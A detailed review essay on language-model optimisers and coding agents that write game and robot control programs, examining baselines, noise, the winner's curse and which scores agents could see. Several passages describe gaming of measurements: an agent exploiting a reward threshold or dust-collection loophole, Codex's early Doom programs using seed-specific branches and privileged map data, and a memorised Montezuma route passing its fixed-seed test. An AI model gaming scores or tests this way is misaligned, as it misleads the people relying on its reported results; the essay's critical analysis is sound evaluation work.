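The time savings depend on the baseline. The neural methods ran eight copies of each game in parallel, but Kuang and colleagues note that another method with 32 copies reaches about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes. That beats the code policy's score in about a third of the time. The saving in game steps is much larger. Twenty rounds of up to 4,400 steps come to at most 88,000, whereas the standard neural runs used 10 million.

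The baseline scores are reasonable. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists PPO scores in Breakout from 114 to 409 for different revisions of the same OpenAI code, so Kuang and colleagues' PPO score of 443 is, if anything, high.

### Did the baselines see the same thing?

The code policies and the neural networks received different inputs. The baseline numbers came largely from CleanRL, an open-source library whose Atari versions of PPO and DQN take pixels as input. The neural networks therefore had to learn to find the ball, while the code policies received its coordinates.

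Learning from pixels probably did not lower the networks' final scores by much. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on object positions in eight games, it did about as well as PPO trained on pixels, or better. But the training times are hard to compare, because the networks spent some of that time learning to recognise objects.

Nie and colleagues fixed this in a larger study of eight games by training DQN and PPO on OCAtari's objects. They scaled scores so that random play is 0 and human play is 100.

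| Method | Median time to best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 292 minutes | 71.5 |
| PPO | 219 minutes | 108.1 |
| Code policy | 8 minutes | 44.3 |

The code policies were about 26 times faster than PPO but scored less than half as much. The middle half of their scores ran from 3 to 100, so some programs barely beat random play and others matched a person. These results are weaker than the 2025 results on three games, even though the neural baselines, which a master's student adapted in about three days with little tuning, were not especially strong.

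Even here the inputs weren't quite equal. The networks received rows of numbers, while the language model received entries labelled "Ball" and "Player", whose roles in a game it had already learned in training.

### A short rollout is a proxy for the game

Kuang and colleagues also tried to train a Pong program on feedback from the 400-step rollouts alone. The program never scored more than 7 points, but it reached 21 when the optimiser was given feedback from full games.

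The score of a short rollout is a proxy for the score of a whole game, and it ranks programs correctly only if the part it covers resembles the rest. In Breakout, the early part differs from the rest because the ball mostly hits the lower bricks at first, and the upper bricks send it back faster. A program that keeps the paddle under the ball and one that calculates where the ball will land may both return every ball for 300 steps, so their scores give no basis for choosing the second. In a full game, the first program would start losing lives once the ball sped up.

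This is overfitting to the opening of the game, and it shows up when the program plays a full game. But the full-game score shows only that something goes wrong later. The trace still covers only the opening, where the program may not have made the mistake, so the language model has to guess what the mistake was, though its guesses were good enough in Pong.

Because the full-game messages contained advice as well as a score, the Pong experiment changed two things at once and cannot separate their effects. Judging from the messages, I think most of the gain came from the score, since advice such as "try improving paddle positioning" is obvious to anyone who has seen Pong.

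The Breakout messages were also flawed, because they understated the score needed to win. They describe 320 points as "only 30 points short of winning", which puts a win at 350, although the maximum score is 864. Kuang and colleagues deliberately set the score bands low so that the targets were achievable within short rollouts. Their best program scored 353. Its closeness to 350 may be a coincidence, since the program came from the last of the 20 rounds, but the messages gave the optimiser no target above 350. A coding agent later wrote a program that scores the full 864, as the next section describes.

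### How much the researchers supplied

The abstract claims that the agents improve themselves "with minimal human intervention". People did stay out of the loop once it was running. Before that, they wrote the function outlines, the docstrings, the starting code and the feedback messages, and these contain a good deal of the answer. Here is the starting version of Pong's second function, condensed:

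```python
@trace.bundle(trainable=True)
def select_action(self, predicted_y, obs):
    """Paddle's y larger than predicted_y: return 2.
    Smaller: return 3. Aligned: return 0."""
    return random.choice([2, 3])
```

The original code moves at random, but its docstring already states the correct rule, so the optimiser mainly had to translate English into Python. The docstring mislabels action 2 as "down". On this screen y grows downwards, so a paddle with a larger y than the ball has to move up. The winning program repeats the wrong label in its comments but plays perfectly because its action numbers are right.

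Breakout's docstrings give the value of each row of bricks and recommend opening a tunnel to the valuable ones at the top. The function that moves the paddle worked from the start. In Space Invaders, the starting code already fired at any alien lined up with the player. But Nie and colleagues present this rule as one the optimiser learned, starting from code that fired at random. Perhaps the result of one run became the starting code of another. Kuang and colleagues counted the independent paths through each program, a standard measure of complexity. The count rose from 2 to 16 in Pong and from 5 to 24 in Breakout, but only from 20 to 28 in Space Invaders.

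The optimiser inferred some details of the game from the traces. In one trial, Kuang and colleagues left the position of Breakout's right wall out of the docstring. The trace showed the ball moving right at x = 152 and then left at x = 146, and the optimiser correctly put the wall at 152.

The tunnel strategy is less convincing. The best Breakout program of 2025 looks for gaps in the bricks and moves the paddle towards the nearest one, but only while the ball is near the bricks. By the time the ball comes down, the program has gone back to aiming for the predicted landing point, so the gap has almost no influence on how the paddle hits the ball. The 2026 program has the same problem. It shifts the paddle by 4 units to steer the ball towards valuable bricks, then drops the shift once the ball passes the middle of the screen. The high scores more likely come from returning the ball reliably,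 although Nie and colleagues present this code as targeting tunnels and its comments describe it that way.

### One function or several

Nie and colleagues use *starting artifact* for everything the optimiser is given before its first edit, including the division into functions, the documentation and any working code. On the two data-science contests from the first section, they compared starting with several functions to starting with a single function, with equivalent documentation. Several functions led to the better top program on one contest, and a single function did on the other.

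The reversal is weaker than the leaderboard positions suggest. On Spaceship Titanic, the contest where several functions won, the best programs were 80.43% and 80.00% accurate. The leaderboard is so crowded that this small gap changed the rank by 14 percentage points. Averaged over five runs, the two starts were practically level, at 79.69% and 79.65%, so there is little sign that the division into functions mattered there. On the other contest, predicting house prices, the single function was clearly ahead on average too, beating 64.1% of submissions against 43.8% for several functions.

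### One step or many

The *credit horizon* is the number of steps the optimiser receives before each edit. Nie and colleagues compared a short and a long horizon in eight Atari games, with five runs of each per game. With the short horizon, the optimiser rewrote the program after one step, which consists of a single observation, action and reward. With the long horizon, it rewrote the program after a rollout of 25 to 400 steps, depending on the game.

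The longer rollouts did better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix. Single steps did better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. Nie and colleagues suggest that Space Invaders needs longer traces because the player has to coordinate moving and shooting, and the consequences are delayed. They suggest that Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, can benefit from frequent updates based on immediate feedback.

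The Freeway explanation is hard to reconcile with the settings, which list one number of edits for each game, either 20 or 30, apparently for both conditions. If so, the single-step optimiser made no more edits than the other one and had less evidence for each. Over a whole Freeway run it would have seen 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. That is too little to learn much about traffic, so most of the program's skill must have come from the starting code and from what the language model already knew, as in Battleship.

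Chance would also tend to produce a split of four games each way if the horizon made no difference. The experiment better supports Nie and colleagues' more modest conclusion that an optimiser shown far less than a full game can still write a program that plays the full game well.

### One example or several

*Experience batching* means showing the optimiser several independent attempts before each edit. Nie and colleagues tested batches of 1, 3 and 5 questions on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to the reasoning questions in the previous section. The optimiser could edit a prompt and the function that extracts the answer. It was allowed 15 edits at every batch size, so it saw five times as much evidence with batches of 5 as with batches of 1.

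More evidence did not reliably help. Batches of 1 scored highest on three tasks, batches of 3 on three others, and batches of 5 on two. These four tasks show how irregular the pattern is, with accuracy on held-out questions averaged over three runs:

| Task | Batch of 1 | Batch of 3 | Batch of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie recommendation | 88.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |
| Linguistic puzzles | 14.9% | 23.4% | 17.0% |
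| Causal understanding | 37.5% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 53.7% | 29.5% | 52.6% |

There is no obvious reason why three examples should be so much worse than one or five for ambiguous pronouns, and with three runs the difference may well be noise. Larger batches did often speed up the early rounds, but progress could then stall.

Nie and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the best batch size depends on the task. In a follow-up, they rebuilt the question-answering program in LangGraph, another library for language-model programs, and again used OptoPrime to improve it. This time, batches of 5 did best on all three tasks they repeated, although batches of 1 had done best on two of them in the original program. Either small details of the program matter as much as the task, or three runs are too few to identify the best size.

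### All three choices at once

The last experiment optimised a harness instead of a game-playing program. A harness is the code around a language model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and checks its outputs. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 used it to carry out command-line tasks. Nie and colleagues optimised the harness on tasks from the TBLite benchmark and held out a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, to test whether the improvements carried over.

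Nie and colleagues tried 18 combinations of starting harness (a single file or four modules), batch size (1, 5 or 35 tasks) and horizon (10%, 50% or 100% of each attempt). The best TBLite score, 0.800, came from the single file with batches of 5 and half of each attempt. The best Terminal-Bench score, 0.400, came from the four modules with batches of 5 and complete attempts. Changing one choice at a time from the best TBLite combination changed the TBLite score by up to 0.467 for the starting harness, 0.400 for the horizon and 0.333 for the batch size. They conclude that the process is sensitive to all three, and most of all to the starting harness.

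But each score comes from 15 tasks, each attempted once, so one task changes the score by 0.067. The 18 TBLite scores average 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.11. If every task had an independent 0.533 chance of success, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.13. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which somewhat reduces the variation due to chance, so the three choices may still have had an effect, but the grid can't show it with any confidence. Measuring the changes from the highest of 18 noisy scores also exaggerates them.

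Before any optimisation, the four-module harness scored 0.600 on TBLite, and only one of its nine optimised versions beat that. On Terminal-Bench, the best of the nine doubled the original score from 0.200 to 0.400, but this means it solved 6 tasks instead of 3. Choosing that version by its Terminal-Bench score also means the benchmark is no longer a held-out test.

### Dividing up the prompt

Batch size and horizon compete for the same space. If the optimiser sees B tasks and L steps of each, the length of its prompt in tokens is roughly

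C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step L),

where c_code is the length of the harness, c_task is the fixed cost of including a task, such as its instructions, and c_step is the cost of one logged step. For a given C, more tasks mean fewer steps of each.

Nie and colleagues summarise the trade-off with the ratio ρ = c_task / c_step, the number of steps that would take up as much room as one task's fixed text. On TBLite, ρ was about 12 and a horizon of about 8 steps worked well, so they propose a horizon of

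L* ≈ ⅔ρ.

A task then takes up c_step(ρ + ⅔ρ) tokens. The steps account for ⅔ ÷ 1⅔, or 40%, of these, so the rule is to use about 40% of the space for tasks to show what the agent did and 60% to show what the tasks were. An engineer can estimate ρ from around ten trial runs.

They tested the rule on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks where ρ was about 76, which gives a horizon of 51 steps. At each of five prompt lengths, they compared three ways of dividing the space. The rule's choice was at most 0.008 below the best of the three, and 0.003 below on average. Always choosing the longest horizon fell short by 0.029, and always choosing the largest batch fell short by 0.031.

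The rule's advantage over either extreme on DeepSWE is less than two tasks, since there were 53 test tasks and each is worth about 0.019. The rule also picked the middle of the three options at every prompt length, so the experiment mostly shows that moderate horizons did slightly better than extreme ones. When the rule was instead fitted on DeepSWE and tested on TBLite, it chose 8 steps at a prompt length of 65,000 tokens and scored 0.441, while 31 steps scored 0.626. The evidence so far supports using the rule as a first guess when a search isn't practical, but not much more.

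### Why so few teams use automated optimisation

Tools for optimising agents are easy to obtain, so Nie and colleagues blame the difficulty of these choices for the 9% adoption figure mentioned in the first section. The figure comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed people who build agents. The relevant question covered only how they write system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, and not automatic changes to an agent's code. Of the 53 systems in the answers, about five (9%) used a prompt optimiser such as DSPy. Nie and colleagues describe the figure as including simple prompt tuning with a language model's help, but people who drafted prompts with such help were a separate group of 45%.

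Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, only one of which had explored automated optimisation. The teams preferred methods that they could control and understand and that let them make changes quickly. Pan and colleagues speculate that automated optimisers might add engineering work, which partly fits Nie and colleagues' explanation. But nobody asked the teams whether they had tried to choose a batch size or a horizon and given up.

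Judging by the interviews, a simpler obstacle is that many teams have nothing to optimise against. Three-quarters of the teams interviewed had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in live use. Coding agents can run tests within minutes, but an agent that handles insurance approvals may get feedback only when a patient's treatment is delayed or the company loses money. The survey closed in October 2025, so it provides little evidence about teams whose coding agents can now write the tests and run the whole loop themselves.

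## Coding agents that maintain a control program: Breakout, robot gaits and StarCraft

In spring 2026 OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running gpt-5.4, wrote a Breakout program that scores 864, the maximum. OptoPrime's best program had scored 353. Jiayi Weng describes the Codex experiment in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, published that May. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of game environments, and wanted scripted players that took little compute to run, to check that the games behaved correctly.

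OptoPrime works from whatever a researcher puts in its prompt, whereas a coding agent runs its own experiments and can choose what to measure next. This difference mattered when Weng used Codex to play Breakout. Weng first asked only for a strategy that solves the game, and the result was mediocre. It was unclear from the low score whether the program had misread the screen, confused the controls or followed a bad plan. Weng then asked for a whole loop, in which Codex had to probe the controls, write code to locate the ball and paddle, play full games, log every trial, make videos, study the failures and edit the policy. Afterwards it had to simplify the code and check that it still worked.

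Weng calls this *heuristic learning*, a heuristic being a hand-written rule. The agent improves the policy along with its tests, logs, replays and notes, while the model's weights stay fixed. The agent works only between games. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), agents write programs that play from screenshots. Once submitted, a program can't be changed, and it picks actions on a 200-millisecond clock without the model's help.

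### Breakout from 387 to 864

Codex spent its first 9,532 steps finding out how the game works. It matched the ball and paddle in the image to bytes in the console's memory and tested which way each action moved the paddle. Its first real policy scored 99, and by step 43,303 it had one that scored 387.

When the program scored 387, it was already good at returning the ball, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no bricks, so the game continued without any more points. Codex found this in the video and the last few dozen steps of the log. It made the paddle aim off-centre whenever 1,024 steps had passed without a point, which knocked the ball out of its loop, and the score rose to 507. Weng remarks that a person might have kept tuning the accuracy of the returns instead.

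The program next failed on fast, low balls. It aimed the paddle six steps ahead of the ball's sideways movement, which for a ball moving 4 pixels a step was 24 pixels ahead and too far. Codex cut the lead to three steps for these balls, and the score jumped to 839.

The loop-breaking fix caused the last problem. With few bricks left, the program was still aiming the paddle off-centre as the ball arrived, and missed. Codex added a rule for the second half of the game that shrinks the offset to zero over the last eight steps before contact. It also corrected the paddle's position by 2 pixels to allow for a one-step delay in the controls. Several other ideas made no difference. The finished program scored 864 in all three games.

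The intermediate scores are less reliable. Weng's commands for reproducing them play one game each, from a single seed. They also cap the game at 27,000 steps, while the command for the final program allows 108,000, so extra playing time might account for some of the last 25 points.

### What the 14,504 steps paid for

That program read the ball's position from the console's memory. Codex then replaced the memory-reading code with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks by colour in the image, and kept the rest of the controller. The image version scored 310, then 428. It reached 864 once Codex applied the offset-shrinking rule throughout the game. This took seven games, or 14,504 steps.

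Weng warns against quoting 14,504 steps as the number needed to learn Breakout from images. That figure is a *transfer budget*, the number of steps used to adapt a finished controller to image input. The landing prediction, the loop breaker and the offset rule all came from the memory version, which had used 43,303 steps by the time it scored 387 and needed more to reach 864.

### Robot gaits

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. Weng banned neural networks but suggested no method. Codex started with a gait in which the joints follow sine waves and the left and right legs move in opposite phase. This gait had an average score of 2,291 over five seeds. Adding steering feedback and more elaborate waves raised the score to 3,162. A wider parameter search did not reliably improve the score, so Codex changed the design.

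The new controller keeps the rhythm as a base and uses *model predictive control* to plan small corrections to it. At each step it simulates dozens of short sequences of corrections, applies the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The score rose to 3,636 at once and to 6,146 after further tuning. A five-episode check averaged 6,006, which is in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results. A similar combination of rhythm and planning averaged 11,837 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

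The Ant log records 106,300 environment steps for the whole development, but this total must exclude the planner's simulated steps. One version compared 48 candidates over 8 steps, which is 384 simulated steps for every real step, or 384,000 in a 1,000-step episode. The log counts five such episodes as 5,000 steps.

The planner also runs on MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the task. Garnier and colleagues' ban on look-ahead would have disqualified it, but Weng had no such rule, so Codex didn't break the rules. An ordinary neural policy runs without a simulator, so similar scores don't mean that it and the planner solved the same problem.

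### 342 unattended runs

Weng then gave Codex 57 Atari games, with either images or console memory as input, and three attempts at each combination, for a total of 342 runs without human help. The prompt forbade Codex to read the environment's source code, and every step counted, including those spent on debugging.

With scores scaled so that human play is 1, Codex's programs had a median after a million steps of 0.32 when reading images and 0.26 when reading memory, clearly above PPO at the same point. By about 10 million steps they had lost that lead, with medians of 0.81 and 0.59 against roughly 0.88 and 0.92 for two standard versions of PPO. Weng also reports a median of 1.18 from the best run on each game, but picking the best of six runs favours lucky ones.

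It is odd that memory did worse than images, since memory spares the program the work of finding objects. Weng doesn't explain this.

### Montezuma's Revenge: a memorised route

Montezuma's Revenge is hard because the player must get a long way through a room full of hazards before scoring anything. One of the unattended runs scored 400. Its program is essentially a fixed list of 86 *macro-actions*, each a short burst of input, which it plays back over 1,769 steps without adjusting to what is on the screen.

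A recording like this works only if the game unfolds the same way every time. Weng's settings helped by switching off *sticky actions*, an option that makes the console randomly repeat the previous action. With sticky actions on, the timing would slip and the route would probably fail. The published replay also uses one particular seed. The game did award the 400 points, but the program has overfitted by learning one route for one run of the game.

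Weng presents the route as a boundary case and attributes it to the form of the program, arguing that plain if-statements cannot express long plans with ways to recover from mistakes. That may be right, but the test conditions are also partly responsible. Sticky actions were off for all 342 runs, so other programs may contain shorter memorised stretches that their scores would not reveal. Replaying every program with sticky actions on would be a held-out test that takes little compute.

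### Regression tests and simplification

Weng attributes the bad reputation of hand-written rule systems to the difficulty of maintaining them. A new rule fixes one case but breaks another, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. Neural networks have a similar problem, *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task overwrites an old ability. With code, an old ability can be protected by a *regression test*, which reruns an earlier situation and fails if an edit has made the program worse at it. Weng's examples include replays from fixed seeds and written records of failed ideas. A coding agent can maintain all this, which people rarely had time to do.

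Weng also argues that the system must shrink. He thinks the number of parts that depend on each other limits what an agent can maintain, more than the number of lines does. A tidy 500-line program may be easier to change than an 80-line one in which every line affects every other. In the Atari runs, Codex therefore had to simplify the code after each new best score and confirm that the score held. Garnier and colleagues do something similar by removing parts of a controller one at a time and rerunning it. In their turbulent-channel controller, each removal worsened performance.

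Weng lists several ways in which heuristic learning can still fail:

- A new rule breaks an old case.
- A misleading note in the agent's memory keeps sending it in the wrong direction.
- A test is so narrow that the policy learns to exploit it.
- A patch changes an interface that other code relies on.
- Rules pile up until even the agent can't maintain them.

The narrow test is the most awkward of these, because a fixed-seed replay is one. The Montezuma route would always pass its own replay. Regression tests can show that a program still has an ability, but not that the ability was ever general, so they need to be run on fresh seeds as well. Codex's early programs for a level of the shooting game Doom contained branches written for particular seeds, and used map and object information that a player would not have. The final version has neither, and averaged 557 points over ten seeds.

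Weng did not compare the loop with and without regression tests, so their effect is unmeasured. Other studies give better evidence that edits often do damage. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested heuristic learning on 12 games from a student programming competition, ranking agents' programs against archived human ones. In Dorado, a game of mining and combat, the program written by the model GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st place to 2nd. Two edits along the way dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and each time the agent went back to its best version. *Code to Control* (2026), in which a language model also writes game controllers, reports that revisions do not improve the policy steadily.

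Keeping the best-scoring version stops the total score from falling, but the program can still lose individual abilities. An edit can improve its results against ten opponents, make it lose to an eleventh it used to beat, and still raise the total score. Regression tests are useful for catching this.

Yang and colleagues also found that more practice did not always help. When they tripled the budget on four games where GLM-5.3 had done poorly, its best score stayed the same on two. Detailed replays helped more than results alone in all three games where they compared the two. The strongest agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, finished first in 6 of the 12 games. The scores behind these rankings are slightly inflated because each run reports its best result from up to 16 evaluations against the same opponents. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026) avoids this by hiding both the scores used for selection and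 the final test from the agent.

### Reading the simulator's source code

In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave Codex, now running gpt-6-astra, the code that determines how actions change the environment, how it calculates the reward, and when an episode ends. Weng's Atari prompt had forbidden such access. But the finished programs received only the observations available to the conventional methods.

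This table gives the environment steps needed to reach a set target, averaged over successful runs. The last column is the quickest conventional method.

| Task | Target | Codex | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 Stalkers v. 5 Zealots | 80% wins | 19,409 | 1,617,569 |
| StarCraft, 8 v. 9 Marines | 80% wins | 27,413 (2 of 3 runs) | 320,452 |
| StarCraft, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots v. 3 and 6 | 80% wins | 70,711 | 972,874 (1 of 3 runs) |
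| StarCraft, corridor | 80% wins | 47,744 | 2,002,383 (1 of 3 runs) |
| Spread, coordination of 3 agents | −81.78 | 2,500 | 166,667 |
| FourRooms, grid navigation | 80% success | 3,651 | 3,100,000 |
| Lunar lander, no wind | 210.72 | 20,316 | 1,100,000 |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | −99.03 | 59,193 | 566,667 |

Validating a program on Spread takes 100 episodes of 25 steps, which accounts for all 2,500 steps reported for Codex. Its programs must therefore have passed the first time they ran. The figures for the conventional methods on Spread and FourRooms are less precise, because the researchers tested those methods only once every 100,000 steps.

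Reaching the rough-ground target shows very little. For the coordination and physics tasks, the researchers set the target at the worst score from three runs of a conventional method. On rough ground that score was −99, and the penalty for falling over is 100 points. Codex's programs later averaged about −13, so they hadn't solved the task either.

Codex's final programs beat the standard model-free method on 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was the Marines battle, where they won 85% of games and the neural method QMIX won 95%. DreamerV3 beat the programs on both walking tasks.

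In a separate set of experiments, Codex had recorded data but could not run its programs. It averaged 177 on maze tasks and 90 on tasks with a robot arm in a kitchen, while the best conventional averages were 62 and 54. On delicate hand movements it scored only 17, compared with 35 for simple imitation of the recordings. On BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions, Codex solved every test episode without demonstrations.

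### What the StarCraft programs do

A human player would recognise the programs' tactics. In the battle with both unit types, the Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, back away when an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 units for a few steps after firing. The Zealots choose which enemy Stalker to attack by distance, health and shields. Because they all use the same rule, they tend to attack the same target without communicating. Across the four battles, Codex's side lost 35% of its units and QMIX's lost 84%.

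The programs also contain openings written for particular maps. On the corridor map, each of the six units has its own first move, and the group then moves in one direction until step 12 unless an enemy gets very close. In the Marines program, unit 5 has a special rule for step 4. Unlike the Montezuma route, these openings are soon followed by code that responds to the enemy, but they still tie the program to its map.

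Testing on held-out seeds of the same map can't reveal this, so Zhang and colleagues also tried other battles, after letting Codex revise the Marines program once without running it. The revised program won 94% of games with 10 Marines against 11, but 14% with 5 against 6, and none with 27 against 30. When the researchers extended the units' sight, the original program won 98% of games, but the version Codex had revised for the longer sight won 71%.

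### How much the source code helped

The researchers repeated the experiment without access to the source code. On the 16 tasks where Codex could run its programs, the average was higher with the source code on eight, lower on three and the same on five. The StarCraft average was 96.2% with the source code and 91.5% without it, but with three runs per condition, some of that difference may be noise. Runs with the source code cost more on three of the four groups of tasks, including the coordination tasks, where they cost $26 per task against $10.

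These are popular public benchmarks, so gpt-6-astra's training data probably covered many of them, giving it some prior knowledge even without the source code. The comparison may therefore understate how much the code would help with an unfamiliar simulator.

Source code mattered much more when Codex could not experiment. In the harder kitchen dataset, where successful demonstrations are scarce, programs written with access to the source code completed all four jobs in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for programs written without it. The recorded rewards show that a job was finished but not which one. The source code defines when each object counts as in place, so Codex could sort the recordings by job and learn each job separately.

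### Which scores the agent could not see

Zhang and colleagues describe testing the programs on held-out seeds and withholding the results from Codex, so that it could not tune its code to them. This separation is clear in the experiments with recorded data.

It is less clear where Codex could run its programs. The comparison with and without source code uses validation scores that Codex saw during development and used to choose its final program. The Marines result in that comparison, 85.33% with a standard deviation of 18.18, appears unchanged in the paper's other StarCraft tables, so the headline figures may be the same validation scores. Choosing the best of several validations inflates a score somewhat, though this hardly matters for a program that wins 100 games out of 100.

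### When knowing the reward code is fair

An agent that reads the reward code can see exactly what the score measures. In the cleaning robot example from the first section, the agent would find a line that adds up the dust passing through the inlet. It could then work out, before the first rollout, that tipping dust out and collecting it again would raise the score.

Reading the reward code is legitimate when the code defines the task. A chess player has to know what checkmate is, and the kitchen programs need to specify which objects to move. Reading it becomes a problem when a program relies on a shortcut in the measurement. The kitchen code counts a job as done when the object is within 0.30 of its reference position. Using that threshold to sort recordings is harmless, but a program that always left the kettle 0.29 away would get full credit for imprecise work. Designers can usefully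 check whether the program's behaviour would still look good if they measured the result more carefully.

Using facts about the environment raises the same issue. In FourRooms, Codex read in the source code that each internal wall has exactly one opening, so after finding an opening its program could treat the rest of that wall as solid. The program needed 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 without the source code. Using a general rule about the layout in this way is sensible, but using the random-number generator to predict the layout would not be.

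Garnier and colleagues warn that without strict limits an agent may exploit simulator loopholes instead of finding a proper controller. Zhang and colleagues restrict what the finished program can access, which prevents most tampering but not the exploitation of a badly chosen reward.

Zhang and colleagues report no exploitation of the reward, but they don't describe looking for any, so this is weak evidence that none occurred. The four StarCraft programs they publish do nothing suspicious, although winning a battle is so close to the real goal that there is little to exploit. Rewards for partial progress are easier to exploit. When the researchers removed the points for partial progress from the lunar lander task and had Codex write new programs, those programs landed almost every time. This shows that Codex can write programs for the real goal, but not how the programs written for the original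 reward earned their points.

### When the agent chooses its own score

The clearest case of a misleading score in that paper is one that Codex invented to choose between candidate programs, because it had only recorded data and could not run them. For a simulated walking robot, the score mainly measured the error between a program's actions and the recorded ones in situations that had led to high rewards. The program Codex chose reduced this error from 0.086 to 0.073.

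In the simulator, the program scored 3.7 on a scale where expert play is about 100. In at least 67 of 100 episodes, the robot finished behind its starting point. Zhang and colleagues identify no single cause, and they did not test whether the rejected baseline would have walked better. One likely reason for the poor result is that small errors soon put the robot in positions that the recordings don't cover, where matching the recorded actions well doesn't help.

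For one of the mazes, Codex chose a better measure than the one for walking, which only compared a controller's actions with another agent's. Codex fitted a simple model of the moving point to nearly four million recorded steps, then ran nine controllers in that model to estimate where their actions would lead. It picked the one with the best predicted score after penalties for arriving late and for passing too close to walls. The chosen controller scored 240 in the real environment, where the best conventional method averaged 89.

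## AgentOptimizer and POLCA: accepting edits when scores are noisy

OptoPrime applies every readable edit without checking whether it raised the score. In 2024, AgentOptimizer tested each edit and undid those that lowered the score. But an agent's score varies from run to run, so an edit can do well in a single test by luck. POLCA, published in March 2026, addresses this by testing promising edits repeatedly.

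### AgentOptimizer

In *Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents in which a language model chooses the actions and can call Python functions as tools, for example to solve an equation or copy a table from Wikipedia. They kept the model fixed and treated the functions as the weights to be learned. Each agent started with a single function, which ran any Python code the model wrote.

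The optimiser, GPT-4, reads the current functions, the record of the agent's attempts at the training tasks, and whether each attempt succeeded. It then takes up to three actions, one at a time. It can add, revise or remove a function, or reply "TERMINATE" to stop editing.

After each round of edits, the agent attempts all the training tasks again. If the score has dropped, *roll-back* restores the previous functions. The rejected functions and their scores go on a list that is included in GPT-4's next prompts until an improvement clears it. *Early stopping* ends training after ten rounds in a row without an improvement. SkillOpt, a later method that edits an agent's written instructions, keeps a similar buffer of rejected edits, according to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026).

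The tasks were competition mathematics, questions about tables, and GAIA, a set of general questions that can require web searches or reading files. Because the record of all the attempts had to fit in GPT-4's prompt, the training sets contained only 20 questions for each of seven branches of mathematics and 10 for each of the other two task types. On GAIA's test questions, accuracy rose from 16% to 23% for an agent built on GPT-4, and from 12% to 18% for ReAct, an agent that alternates between written reasoning and actions. The two agents gained 5 and 11 points on the table questions. In mathematics, accuracy improved for 11 of the 14 combinations of agent and branch.

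In one of those 11, the GPT-4 agent's training score on counting and probability stayed at 65% while its test score rose from 72.5% to 76.3%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new functions helped with unseen questions but not with the training questions. Luck is a simpler explanation, since the gain is three questions out of 80. The published pseudocode also keeps an update only if the training score improves, so the trained agent may have had the same functions as the untrained one.

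The ablations, which removed parts of the method, have a related problem. They used 80 test questions from each of three branches of mathematics. Of these 240 questions, the agent answered 146 correctly with the full method and 138 without roll-back and early stopping. When GPT-4 rewrote the whole set of functions at once, instead of making a few separate changes, the agent answered 127 correctly, the same as with no training.

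The researchers picked these branches because the full method did especially well on them, and they reused its scores from the main experiment. This selection probably favoured lucky scores for the full method but not for the other versions. Roll-back may well help, but a lead of eight questions is weak evidence for it.

AgentOptimizer also tried drawing a new batch from 100 training questions in each round, because the prompt could not hold them all. This mostly failed, and with batches of 20 the test accuracy fell by 7.8%. The paper's explanation is that the constantly changing examples made the functions unstable. Roll-back may also have made wrong decisions, because it was now comparing scores on different questions, and a harder batch can lower the score even after a good edit.

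### The best of ten useless edits

Suppose an optimiser writes ten edits, none of which changes the agent's true success rate of 50%. The agent tries each edit on 20 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.112,

or about 11 percentage points. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the ten edits therefore scores, on average,

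50 + 1.54 × 11.2 ≈ 67%.

If the original agent solved 10 of its 20 tasks, the chance that at least one edit beats it is 99.5%. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring agent will almost always keep one of these edits, and the measured gain will be about 17 points, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

Trying the winner again on fresh tasks gives a score of 50% on average, because its luck doesn't carry over. The result depends on which edits get the second test and what happens to the first scores:

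| Re-test | Extra attempts | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67% |
| Winner only, using the fresh score | 20 | 50% |
| Winner only, averaging both scores | 20 | 59% |
| All ten, then choosing the best average | 200 | 62% |

The re-test that uses the fewest runs gives the most accurate figure here because no selection follows it. Its standard error is still 11 points, and a useless edit will score above 10 out of 20 on the second test 41% of the time. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take 400 tasks. The tasks also have to be new, because repeating the original 20 averages out the agent's own randomness but doesn't remove the advantage of an edit that happens to suit those tasks.

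Real edits differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average overstatement as

(1 − h) σ κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between edits, and κ is the 1.54 above (1.03 for four edits, 1.77 for sixteen). For useless edits h is 0, which gives the 17 points. If real differences contributed as much variance as luck, σ would be 15.8 points and the winner's score would still be 12 points too high.

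In one set of experiments, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions in a loop. When a loop reused the same 16 test questions throughout, its final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposed edits improved on the current instruction.

Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the run's budget. It cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

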